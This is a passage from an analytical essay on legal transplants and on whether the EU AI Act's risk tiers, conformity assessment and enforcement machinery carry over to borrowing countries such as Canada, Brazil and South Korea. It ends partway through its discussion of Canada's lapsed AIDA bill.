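# Do risk-tiered AI rules work when copied into different legal systems?

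## What happens when a law is copied, and what would count as success

A risk-tiered AI law sorts AI systems into classes by the harm they could do and sets different duties for each class. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on a class of "high-risk" systems and requires little or nothing of most others. As Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, the legislature fixes the classes in advance, rather than leaving regulators to assess each system individually. Lawmakers in other countries have drafted similar laws. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, Brazil's Senate passed one in December 2024, and South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Anyone judging such a law has to ask whether the tiers still work without the regulators, courts and technical standards that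 surround them in Europe.

Comparative lawyers have argued over that kind of question for half a century, mostly about contracts, marriage and trade unions. They call it a legal transplant when one country enacts a rule or institution from another legal system. The country that takes the rule is the borrower, and the place it comes from is the origin.

### How far a rule can travel

Legal systems commonly copy rules from one another, as the legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974). According to Graziadei's account of the field, the book singled out borrowing as a major subject for comparative law. One of Watson's examples is a set of rules on the property of married couples, which passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western American states. Legrand attacked the idea of legal transplants in a 1997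 article. Its Portuguese version, *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, quotes Watson as concluding that moving legal rules is socially easy and that the belief in a close tie between law and society is a fallacy. Watson even expected that drafting a single basic code of private law for the Western world would be fairly easy.

Watson's explanation is that lawyers have to argue from authority, so they would rather adopt an existing foreign rule than invent one. *Legal Irritants* (Teubner, 1998) accepts much of this but counters with William Ewald's work on the American Revolution, which roughly supports Watson on private law but contradicts him on public law, where politics plainly drove the change. The distinction matters here because an AI act is largely public law, giving powers to regulators and exposing companies to penalties, while Watson's richest evidence concerns private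 law.

Watson had offered a general rule, but the labour lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund proposed a scale of how easily legal rules transfer. *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) puts a carburettor at one end and a kidney at the other, with legal rules in between. A mechanic who moves a carburettor to another car of the same model need only fit it properly, but a surgeon who transplants a kidney has to worry that the new body will reject it. A shipowner's liability for cargo is close to the carburettor. Rules that organise courts, legislatures and agencies are closest to the kidney because they determine who holds power.

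Montesquieu thought in the eighteenth century that climate, religion, trade and custom tied laws to their own nations. Kahn-Freund's central claim was that in industrial countries most of these ties had weakened while political ties had grown stronger. He pointed to three political factors: the divide between democracies and dictatorships, the differences between presidential and parliamentary government, and the influence of organised interests such as employers, unions and churches. His evidence came from family law. England took even details of its divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand, although one would expect divorce to be among the hardest subjects to transplant. Ireland continued to refuse divorce altogether, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy.

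His main cautionary example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which borrowed heavily from American labour law. In the United States a regulatory commission, the National Labor Relations Board, decides which union an employer must recognise. The British Act gave similar decisions to a court. Kahn-Freund objected that these are policy choices, for which a parliamentary system expects ministers to answer to Parliament, as judges cannot. He accepted that some institutions could be copied. Many European countries had successfully adopted the French model of a separate administrative court, and Britain had done the same with the continental labour tribunal. But his reasoning suggests that a list of regulated AI uses should be easier to copy than the authority that enforces it, and that a country borrowing the European rules should ask which interest groups and agencies make them work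 in Europe.

Legrand rejects the whole scale, including the carburettor end. He argues that a rule consists of words and the meaning people give them. Judges and lawyers supply much of that meaning, drawing on training and a culture they absorbed long before any particular case. Interpreters in another country give the same words a different meaning, so the borrower transplants only the words and ends up with a different rule. His example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, a 1982 decision in which the House of Lords required people with public-law complaints to use a special procedure. The split between public and private law had made sense in nineteenth-century France, which had an inquisitorial procedure and judges versed in administration. England had neither, and the decision led to a long dispute over which cases counted as public law.

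It is a good example, but the word "impossible" depends on a definition. If a transplant has to carry its full original meaning, and meaning always belongs to a culture, then no transplant can succeed and no evidence could show otherwise. Legrand concedes that he makes his claim about differing cultures before any empirical demonstration. Teubner asks how he would explain the many institutions that Western countries have exchanged quickly and smoothly. Watson replied that he had always held that a rule changes when it moves, and that even within one country a rule means different things to different people, as a ban on cocaine does to a street dealer and to the neighbours. Legrand and Watson therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect the borrowed rule to differ from the original. They disagree about whether the difference matters, and Watson's answer was that practising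 lawyers and business people mostly notice differences in the rules themselves.

Teubner proposed dropping the transplant metaphor because it suggests that a legal system will either accept a foreign rule or reject it. He argued that a foreign rule more often works as an irritant that upsets existing arrangements and leads lawyers to rebuild both the rule and the law around it. His example was "good faith", a German and continental principle that a European directive on unfair consumer contracts forced into British law in 1994. British judges had earlier called the idea "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". German courts and professors had spent a century developing good faith into an elaborate system, with separate doctrines for adding duties to a contract, limiting the abuse of rights and rewriting a bargain after a great upheaval. Teubner guessed that English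 courts would instead work outward from familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or carrier and shipper, and end up with a British good faith unlike the German one. A measure meant to unify European contract law would thus create a new difference.

Teubner also thought that Kahn-Freund, writing in the early 1970s, had given the Cold War too much weight. Some rules depend on political institutions, but others depend on how an economy organises production, or on technology, science or health care, and these rules resist transfer unless the other field changes too. Teubner calls this tight coupling, and he counts standard-setting among the processes that produce it. His account is more useful than Kahn-Freund's for AI regulation because the European high-risk rules rely on technical standards as well as public authorities. The irritant thesis is weak, however, because almost any outcome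 fits it. A rule that falls out of use and a rule that works well in altered form both count as having irritated the system, and a legislator cannot use the theory to judge which outcome to expect or prefer.

### What the transplant effect measures

All four writers argue from cases they chose. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001), published in the *European Economic Review* in 2003, is the best-known attempt at a quantitative comparison. It divides 49 non-socialist countries by how each first acquired a comprehensive formal legal order, in most cases during the nineteenth century. Ten were "origins", which had developed their law largely at home, and the other 39 had received theirs from abroad.

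The paper then splits those 39 countries into "receptive" and "unreceptive" transplants. A country was receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions (or at least made an informed choice among models), or if its population was already familiar with the law's basic principles. Eleven countries qualified, including Japan and Canada. Japan qualified by adaptation. Its reformers studied foreign law for decades, began with French drafts, settled mainly on German models and left room for local custom. Canada qualified by familiarity, because English-speaking settlers brought English law with them. The other 28, including Brazil and South Korea, were unreceptive.

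To measure how well legal institutions work, which they call legality, the authors combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten: the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks of expropriation and of broken contracts. A statistical technique, principal components analysis, supplied the weights. The resulting index runs in the sample from 8.5 to 21.9. Two regressions followed, one for legality and one for income per head (GNP, in natural logarithms). After the authors had removed terms that made no significant difference, they had:

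legality = 16.73 − 3.02 U − 2.06 F + 4.27 O

ln(income) = 2.93 + 0.33 × legality + 0.65 C

U equals one if the country is an unreceptive transplant, F if its law is derived from French law, O if it belongs to the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), and C if its law is derived from French or German law. Each variable equals zero otherwise.

An unreceptive transplant thus scores about three points lower on legality, or 70 percent of a standard deviation, while receptive transplants do not differ measurably from origins. The second equation, for income, does not include U, so it links unreceptive transplants to income only through legality. Each point of legality is associated with a difference of 0.33 log points in income, so a three-point drop corresponds to roughly one log point, or an income some 63 percent lower. For Colombia, the paper's estimates imply that a receptive transplant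 would have been associated with an income of about $3,785 per head in 1994, compared with the actual $1,400.

The study's most useful lesson for anyone comparing AI statutes clause by clause is that countries with much the same written protections had very different institutions for applying them. On an index of shareholder protection, the receptive countries average 3.27 and the unreceptive ones 2.89. On creditors' rights, the unreceptive countries score higher, at 2.58 compared with 1.91. Neither gap is statistically significant.

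The main result held when the authors recoded disputed cases such as Mexico, Spain and the United States, and when they used a different set of ratings for 1997–98. But with only 49 countries, much depends on a few cases. The categories also overlap heavily with wealth. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. In Canada, Australia and New Zealand, "familiarity" arrived with European settlers, who brought much besides legal knowledge, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of whatever else they brought.

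The main limit in applying this study to AI laws is that Berkowitz and colleagues coded how countries received whole legal systems, long ago and often under foreign rule. South Korea's entry records the codes that Japan imposed during its colonial occupation, and Brazil's ends in 1865. Neither entry is much evidence of how a modern legislature handles a single statute. If the coding were used to forecast how AI laws would fare, it would favour Canada over South Korea, but of the two countries' bills, only Canada's lapsed. Berkowitz and colleagues also propose that law works where people understand it well enough to use it and where judges and officials can develop it in response, and this mechanism does carry over to AI laws. From it they cautiously recommend only that a country borrow from one with a similar legal heritage, or invest heavily in information and training before adopting the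 law.

In a companion study, *Evolution of Corporate Law and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Pistor, Keinan and colleagues followed company law in six countries and found that transplanted law often went unchanged for long periods and then changed radically, even erratically. They also found that foreign models were still dominant years after the first borrowing. A country that copies an AI law may therefore find it hard to keep the copy up to date.

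### Why legislatures copy, and what they may be copying

Kahn-Freund identified three purposes a legislature may have in copying foreign law: to make its law uniform with that of other countries, to respond to a social change it shares with them, or to bring about a change at home. He expected the third to cause the most trouble. In 2003 Jonathan Miller, drawing largely on Argentine history, classified legal borrowing by the motives of the people involved. Some borrow to avoid having to work out their own solution. Others borrow because a foreign government or lender makes it a condition. Local lawyers or officials may champion a foreign model in which they have invested their careers, and a government may borrow in the hope that the source's prestige will give its own law authority.

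These motives mix, and they do not determine how well a copied law works. Japan began codifying its law under foreign pressure and still became one of the receptive transplants. Colombian legislators freely chose to adopt Spain's 1829 commercial code, but they copied it almost blindly. One of their few changes was to drop the requirement that the state approve new corporations, apparently without considering the effect on business. When Colombia revised the code on a Chilean model late in the century, it introduced the requirement, which most other countries had by then abandoned.

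The motive for copying a law matters most when the government gains from having the law whether or not it works. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study why public agencies in poor countries fail to improve, call the result isomorphic mimicry. A state sets up an agency with the right name, statute and organisation chart, wins approval for it, and never acquires the ability to do the job. Berkowitz and colleagues describe cases that fit, though they do not use the term. Russia imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet region, but companies kept systematically violating shareholders' rights. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

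An AI law is easy to imitate in this sense. A legislature can quickly enact risk tiers, a duty of human oversight and a supervisory authority, and the text will look complete. If a new authority has few staff, that may be a sign of mimicry or just of a slow start. Telling them apart requires watching over time whether the authority opens cases and whether companies change anything because of it.

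### The Brussels effect

European rules also spread without foreign legislatures copying them. Companies often follow European rules even in countries with looser ones, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. Almada lists the five conditions in Bradford's theory. The European market must be large enough that companies want to be in it, and the EU must be able to write and apply rules for it. The rules must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably meet other countries' rules too. Regulation must not greatly change demand for the product. Finally, making separate versions for Europe and for everywhere else must be impractical for the company.

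Where these hold, companies adopt the European rule worldwide for their own convenience, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when other legislatures enact similar laws, partly because companies that already bear the cost lobby for their competitors to bear it too. People now use "Brussels effect" loosely for any European influence, but judging a borrowed law requires keeping the two effects separate. A legislature can copy the AI Act without changing what any company does, and companies may follow the Act even in a country that has no AI law.

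Almada doubts that the AI Act will spread as widely as the EU's data protection law did. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the high-risk rules. Because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, its law may also not be the strictest, and complying with it would then not guarantee compliance elsewhere. Companies may prefer to build separate products or lobby against the European model, and governments that talk of digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid it. He notes that commentators sometimes describe South Korea's law and Japan's bill as influenced by the EU, even though both focus on promoting innovation and leave out the AI Act's stricter requirements.

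It can be hard to tell whether a copied law has changed what companies do, because the European AI Act applies directly to some companies outside Europe when people inside the Union use the output of their systems. A Brazilian or Korean exporter that documents its system carefully and keeps a trained person in charge of it may do so because of the law at home, because the European Act binds it, or because one worldwide procedure is cheaper than two. Only the first reason counts in favour of the copied law, so firms that sell only in their home market are a better test.

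### Five tests and two yardsticks

The first test of a borrowed AI law is whether the legislature enacted it and brought it into force. Watson's histories rarely go further, which was enough for his purpose. A bill that fails this test has changed no one's legal duties, but an election or a crowded legislative calendar may explain the failure better than any flaw in the borrowed idea.

The next consideration is coverage, meaning whether the copied law applies to the same systems as the original. Identical wording does not guarantee that it will. Britain's Race Relations Act 1968 took its ban on discrimination by "national origin" from the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Kahn-Freund cites a House of Lords case to show that the phrase could mean something very different in a country without America's history of immigration. The term "high risk" is at least as open to reinterpretation.

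A copied law may cover the same things as the original and still require different conduct. The German and American laws that inspired Britain's 1971 rules on unfair dismissal allowed a worker to win back the job. The British version offered only capped compensation, because English lawyers held to an old doctrine that courts should not enforce a contract of employment. A British employer could therefore pay compensation instead of taking a worker back, while a German or American employer might have had to reinstate the worker.

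Enforcement is the fourth test, and it includes the institutions on which the original law depends. The 1971 Act also set up a register of trade unions, which may have been partly based on an Australian model. In Australia, registration gave a union full access to compulsory arbitration. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, so its unions lacked the main Australian reason to register, and Kahn-Freund was not surprised that this part of the Act did not work. Even with the right institutions, a copied law can fail if people ignore it. Turkey adopted the entire Swiss civil code, but anthropologists found that rural villagers had largely rejected its family law.

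The last test is whether the law reduces harm. This test matters most to the people whom AI systems affect, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires estimating what would have happened without the law. The numbers of complaints and fines are poor substitutes because they can rise either when systems do more harm or when a regulator starts investigating.

Coverage and conduct measure a borrowed law against the European original. They show whether the borrower has kept the European meaning, which matters to a company that wants one compliance procedure for several markets and to regulators who want to compare their experience. A borrower may reasonably judge the law by its own aims instead, and a law can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Japan departed from its German model where local custom called for it, and Berkowitz and colleagues count that adaptation in its favour.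 Colombia kept close to the Spanish text and got little from it. Similarly, a legislature might drop a European requirement for outside inspection because it has no inspectors, and set up a complaints office instead. The law would no longer impose the European duty, but it would have done what the country needed if the office found the harmful systems and got them corrected.

The second yardstick is open to abuse, because a government that wanted only the prestige of a European-looking law would succeed as soon as the law passed. The aims that count are therefore the protections the law promises the public, whatever its sponsors hoped to gain.

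## What the European risk tiers rely on to work

The text of the European AI Act leaves much for standards bodies, company engineers, inspectors, Commission officials and judges to work out. By December 2026, most of them had not finished, and some had not begun. Comparing a borrowed AI law with the Act therefore takes more than reading the two texts.

### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The table splits the high-risk level in two because systems can qualify as high-risk in two ways, which have different start dates.

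| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell the system or use it in this way | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for nudification apps and tools that generate child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | Sorting job applications; scoring exams; credit scoring | The duties in Articles 9 to 15, among others | 2 December 2027 |
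| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | Safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Much the same duties, alongside the law on the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; generated images and audio | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on sale |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; video games | No specific duties | None |

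The last row is slightly too simple, because every provider and deployer also has a duty concerning "AI literacy", meaning that staff who work with AI should understand it. At first companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reduced this to taking measures that support it. The Act also has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which it classifies by capability rather than use.

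Most of the Act's requirements apply to the high-risk tier. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, must run a process for finding and reducing risks (Article 9) and meet quality criteria for its training and testing data (Article 10). It must write technical documentation (Article 11), build the system to log events automatically (Article 12), and make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output (Article 13). People must be able to oversee the system in use (Article 14), and the system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks (Article 15).

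The law professor Ebers (2024) points out in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the wording of these duties is very open. Article 13 requires a "sufficiently" transparent system, Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate" with the risks, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so an engineer cannot build a compliant system from the wording alone.

The drafters left the wording open on purpose. They took their method from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, legislators set general requirements and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks that the product complies, sometimes with an outside inspector, and public authorities police what is on sale. The AI Act treats the AI system as the product and its provider as the manufacturer.

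### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. Employment is one of the eight areas in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk unless the company can show under Article 6 that it poses no significant risk. The company's engineers need to know what "appropriate" accuracy means for ranking candidates.

A harmonised standard should help them. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request. The company does not have to follow a standard. If it does, and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the tool meets the legal requirement the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why.

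A standard can specify how to calculate an error rate and which groups of applicants to test separately. A limit on how much worse the tool may perform for older applicants than for younger ones is harder to set, because that is a question of discrimination law. If a technical committee writes a figure into the standard, it makes a decision that the legislators avoided, but if it doesn't, the company has to choose the figure.

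The company must then carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets its requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Under *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, the company does this alone for every listed use except biometrics. The procedure, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the company to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examine its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verify that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

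No outsider has to see the company's self-assessment before the first employer starts using the system to rank applicants. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and companies know their own systems best. It also means the company's interpretation of "appropriate" stands until somebody challenges it.

Among the uses EU law lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may need assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Providers of these systems can assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. Providers of other listed systems, such as hiring software, assess themselves even when there is no standard to follow, so they have to interpret the law on their own.

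AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, goes through the assessment that medical-device law requires, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements. A notified body adds a second judgement from specialists who see many manufacturers' products. A country without such specialists cannot get that judgement by copying Article 43.

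Before selling its hiring tool, the company enters it in an EU database. Registration lets authorities, journalists and rejected applicants find out that the system exists, without adding any technical requirement. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, despite falling in a listed category, must also register it and keep a written assessment that authorities can request. The European Union kept both duties in the Omnibus and shortened the registration form.

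Once the tool is on sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand documents, inspect premises, order corrections and take the tool off the market. The provider has to monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the documentation through the authority, so an equality body handling a complaint about biased hiring could see test results that applicants would not get.

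The European Commission, rather than a national authority, may supervise a company that sells a hiring tool. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A small firm that builds its ranking tool on another company's model remains under the national authority's supervision. If the model's developer sold a similar tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but national authorities would still supervise the employers using the tool.

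The Commission also fills gaps by writing guidelines on how the high-risk requirements apply. The company could use these to find out whether a simple points-scoring program needs the same oversight as one that learns from past hiring decisions, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses without a new law, although Parliament or the Council (the ministers of the member states) can object.

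If the company and an authority disagree, national courts hear the dispute and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what a provision means. The answer then applies in all 27 member states. Ebers argues that officials and judges must interpret the Act according to proportionality, the EU treaty principle that a public body must choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures. A jurisdiction that copies the word "appropriate" does not acquire this principle or the Court along with it. Its judges will apply the doctrines they were trained in, as Legrand would expect.

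### How much of this exists in Europe

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have fallen far behind on the standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. After the bodies missed that deadline, the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed it again. The first standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management under Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. The others were still in development, so the hiring company had no harmonised standard for the accuracy, data or oversight of the tool itself.

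National governments were late too. The Act's governance chapter began to apply in August 2025, but in July 2026 the EU legislature still cited "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The explanatory recitals at the start of the Omnibus do not specify how many of the 27 member states were late.

As a stopgap for the shortage of notified bodies, the Omnibus lets those that already inspect other regulated products assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided that an earlier check covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Some guidance will also arrive late. The Commission has until August 2027 to explain how companies can combine the AI requirements with existing product law. It has until September 2027, three months before the rules for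 listed uses begin, to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale.

The hiring company originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. The European Union postponed that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the one for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the date the legislature adopted the Omnibus, but the Official Journal dates Parliament's vote to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

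Some systems will stay exempt after the deadline. If the hiring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so the value of this exemption will depend on what counts as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

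The delay is evidence that the tiers depend on standards, guidance and authorities. The legislature had a complete text with fixed classes and detailed duties, but it concluded that applying the duties on time without these supports would raise costs too much and might keep the duties from being applied effectively. This was the legislature's own justification for a decision that many companies welcomed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the Omnibus was also presented as a way to cut burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. Politics may therefore explain part of the delay, but the missed deadlines for standards are documented and came before it.

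A country that copied the high-risk duties in 2024 or 2025 copied rules that no European company had yet had to follow. South Korea's law took effect nearly two years before the European rules for listed uses will apply. Researchers cannot yet compare how companies behave under the two sets of rules, because only the text and timetable of the European ones are available.

### Whether a product-safety law is harder to export

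The EU chose the product-safety form partly because it has limited powers over fundamental rights but can make common rules for its internal market. Article 1 of the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), accordingly lists improving that market as a purpose. The form was also practical because European officials and manufacturers had decades of experience with it.

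The Act's product-safety approach is an awkward fit for protecting rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition suits a machine that might crush a hand, but it works less well when hundreds of employers use a ranking tool that puts older applicants at a small disadvantage each time, and the same people keep losing out.

Ebers expects foreign legislatures to find the AI Act harder to copy than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR deals with one policy problem, protecting personal data, whereas AI raises many loosely related problems in areas from medical devices to policing, and governments do not agree on which to regulate. Governments also differ on what is acceptable even when they endorse the same principles. All the G20 countries endorse fairness in AI, for example, but Ebers cites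 research contrasting European proposals to ban facial recognition with China, where systems that recognise ethnicity are permissible.

Ebers also argues that the Act depends on the surrounding EU law on products, discrimination and data protection, and that a copy without that law would be "neither comprehensible nor meaningful". This is convincing for regulated products, because a safety component becomes high-risk only if EU product law already requires a third party to assess the product. In a country with no such law, the copied rule would have nothing to refer to. For the listed uses, the argument is an exaggeration. Any country can understand a rule that software for ranking job applicants must keep logs, although its authorities will still have to decide what a sufficient log contains.

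The GDPR gives people rights they can enforce directly through a regulator or a court, while the AI Act gives them little more than a right to complain and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. A country could therefore start applying a copy of the GDPR with one regulator and its ordinary courts, without a standards body. That regulator must still be independent and competent, which many countries have found hard to achieve.

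Countries may also copy the product-safety form too readily. Most national parliaments can legislate directly on fundamental rights. If they copy the AI Act, they take on a compromise that the EU made because of its treaties, and they may believe they have protected rights when they have mainly required paperwork. Ebers concludes that countries without the EU's constraints should protect rights by other means.

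A legal system that lets people sue over AI decisions still needs product duties. The European Commission observes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant was treated unfairly. People who never learn that software rejected them will not sue. Duties on the provider apply before any harm occurs and do not depend on the victim noticing it. A country that copies the EU rules can have both kinds of rule, and it has more freedom than the EU to combine them.

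### Whether the tiers follow risk

Ebers favors regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not based on risk. Some of these objections are stronger than others. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, supported the paper, which Ebers describes as independent research.

The most serious problem concerns evidence. According to Ebers, neither the Act's recitals nor any accompanying EU document explains how the Commission chose the areas in Annex III. The Commission relied heavily on public consultation and admitted in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added further items with little explanation. Ebers also sees politics in the chapter on general-purpose models, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.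 Ebers says France and Germany lobbied to keep two of their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below this threshold.

The Commission said that evidence was scarce because nobody had the data or the means to monitor AI. Logs, incident reports and a public register can produce that evidence, so a legislature that waited for good statistics on hiring software before regulating it might wait indefinitely. This justifies starting with a provisional list, but it doesn't justify the particular list the EU chose. A country that copies the list has even less reason to assume that its eight areas are the ones where AI does the most harm in that country.

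The closed list also covers some harmless systems and misses some risky ones. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall within Annex III because of the sector it serves, and the provider has to document why the tool should be exempt. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may escape the high-risk rules because it is not legally a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health. Ebers would prefer to assess risk case by case. That would be more accurate, but it would need many more expert officials, and the EU has had trouble setting up its authorities even for a fixed list. A list also lets companies know roughly which rules apply to them.

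Two of the other objections are in tension. Ebers complains that the Act treats violations of rights as matters of degree, when an act is either lawful or not. Ebers also complains that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. Medical-device law allows a manufacturer to justify an opaque diagnostic system by showing that its benefits outweigh the risks, and it is unclear whether the AI Act does. It is hard to demand that regulators weigh benefits more and rights less when assessing the same system. European courts already accept proportionate limits on many rights, so the claim that rights allow no degrees is the weaker of the two. Ebers acknowledges that the Commission must consider benefits when it adds to the list of high-risk uses, but wants them to count as a separate test.

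Ebers adds that the Act defines AI so broadly that predictable rule-based software can face the same duties as systems that learn from data. Ebers also identifies provisions that largely address this problem. The data requirements in Article 10 apply mainly to systems that train on data, and words such as "appropriate" and "commensurate" allow the Commission to ask less of simpler systems. This vague wording makes the Act hard to apply without standards and guidance, but it also leaves room for them to correct the Act's flaws.

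Ebers's complaint about duplication has already led to changes. A machine containing AI would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law, which set different rules on human oversight and record-keeping. In the Omnibus, the European Union largely removed machinery from the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That fits the hiring company, which will face almost the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026, but it fits a maker of industrial robots less well, since the maker will now deal mainly with one law instead of two.

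## What Canada, Brazil, Korea and others borrowed, and what became of it

### Telling a copy from a coincidence

Two countries can have similar AI laws without either copying the other if both drew on the same earlier text. The most likely common source is the AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019, which Canada and South Korea endorsed as members and Brazil and Peru as non-members. The OECD also wrote a definition of an AI system, which it revised in November 2023 to cover machines that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI Act and the text that Brazil's Senate passed both follow that definition closely. Because both used the OECD's wording, the match doesn't prove that Brazil copied Europe.

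The OECD principles contain no banned uses and no list of high-risk ones, so they can't explain why a law has either. The best evidence of borrowing is a match in details that two sets of drafters would be unlikely to choose independently. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 restricted four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Two years later, the first version of PL 2338 in Brazil's Senate restricted nearly the same four. Risk levels alone are weaker evidence, because Canada's federal government had been sorting its own automated systems into four impact levels since 2019, before the Commission's proposal.

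Dates rarely prove that one country borrowed from another, though they can rule it out. AIDA reached the Canadian Parliament in June 2022 and PL 2338 reached the Brazilian Senate in May 2023, while the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024. If the two countries copied, they copied a draft. That draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament and the Council added during the negotiations. Canada's government proposed its own rules for general-purpose systems in November 2023, and Brazilian senators added some before their vote in December 2024. Both countries may have been following the European text, but they may also have been reacting, as the Europeans were, to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

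In March 2023, Canada's industry department published a companion paper to AIDA, in which it said it had designed the bill's risk-based approach to align with the EU's proposed AI Act, the OECD principles and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. This is good evidence that the drafters consulted the European proposal, but weaker evidence of how much they took from it, because a government benefits from claiming alignment with a large market's rules even when it has copied little.

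Specialists disagree about whether South Korea copied the AI Act. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, writes that Canada, Brazil and South Korea all modelled their bills on it. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and describes South Korea as adopting Europe's language of risk and transparency without its checks before launch. Almada also doubts that the Korean law owes much to Europe. Park looks at the law's structure, a single statute that singles out risky uses across the whole economy, while Bologa and Almada look at how demanding its duties are. Korea's law resembles the European one far more in structure than in duties, so calling it simply "copied" or "not copied" would leave out the most useful information about it.

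### Canada: a bill that lapsed and was not revived

The Canadian government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law. AIDA took from the European proposal the idea of imposing heavy duties on one class of AI systems. Companies responsible for a "high-impact system" would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether their measures worked. They would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister if it caused or was likely to cause serious harm.

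Canada's drafters left out the EU's banned tier and instead proposed criminal offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then occurred. They also left out notified bodies and the CE mark. They exempted federal government institutions, whereas the EU's high-risk list includes policing, border control and public benefits.

Their largest change was to leave out the list of high-risk uses. AIDA defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations, which the government would write only after Parliament had passed the bill. According to the companion paper, this would take about two years. A European company can read Annex III and judge whether its product is on the list, but a Canadian company reading AIDA in 2022 could learn what the duties were without learning whether they applied to it. Members of Parliament could not tell whom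 they were about to regulate. Canada had copied the duties but not the legislature's decision about which uses are risky, which Almada identifies as typical of the European method.

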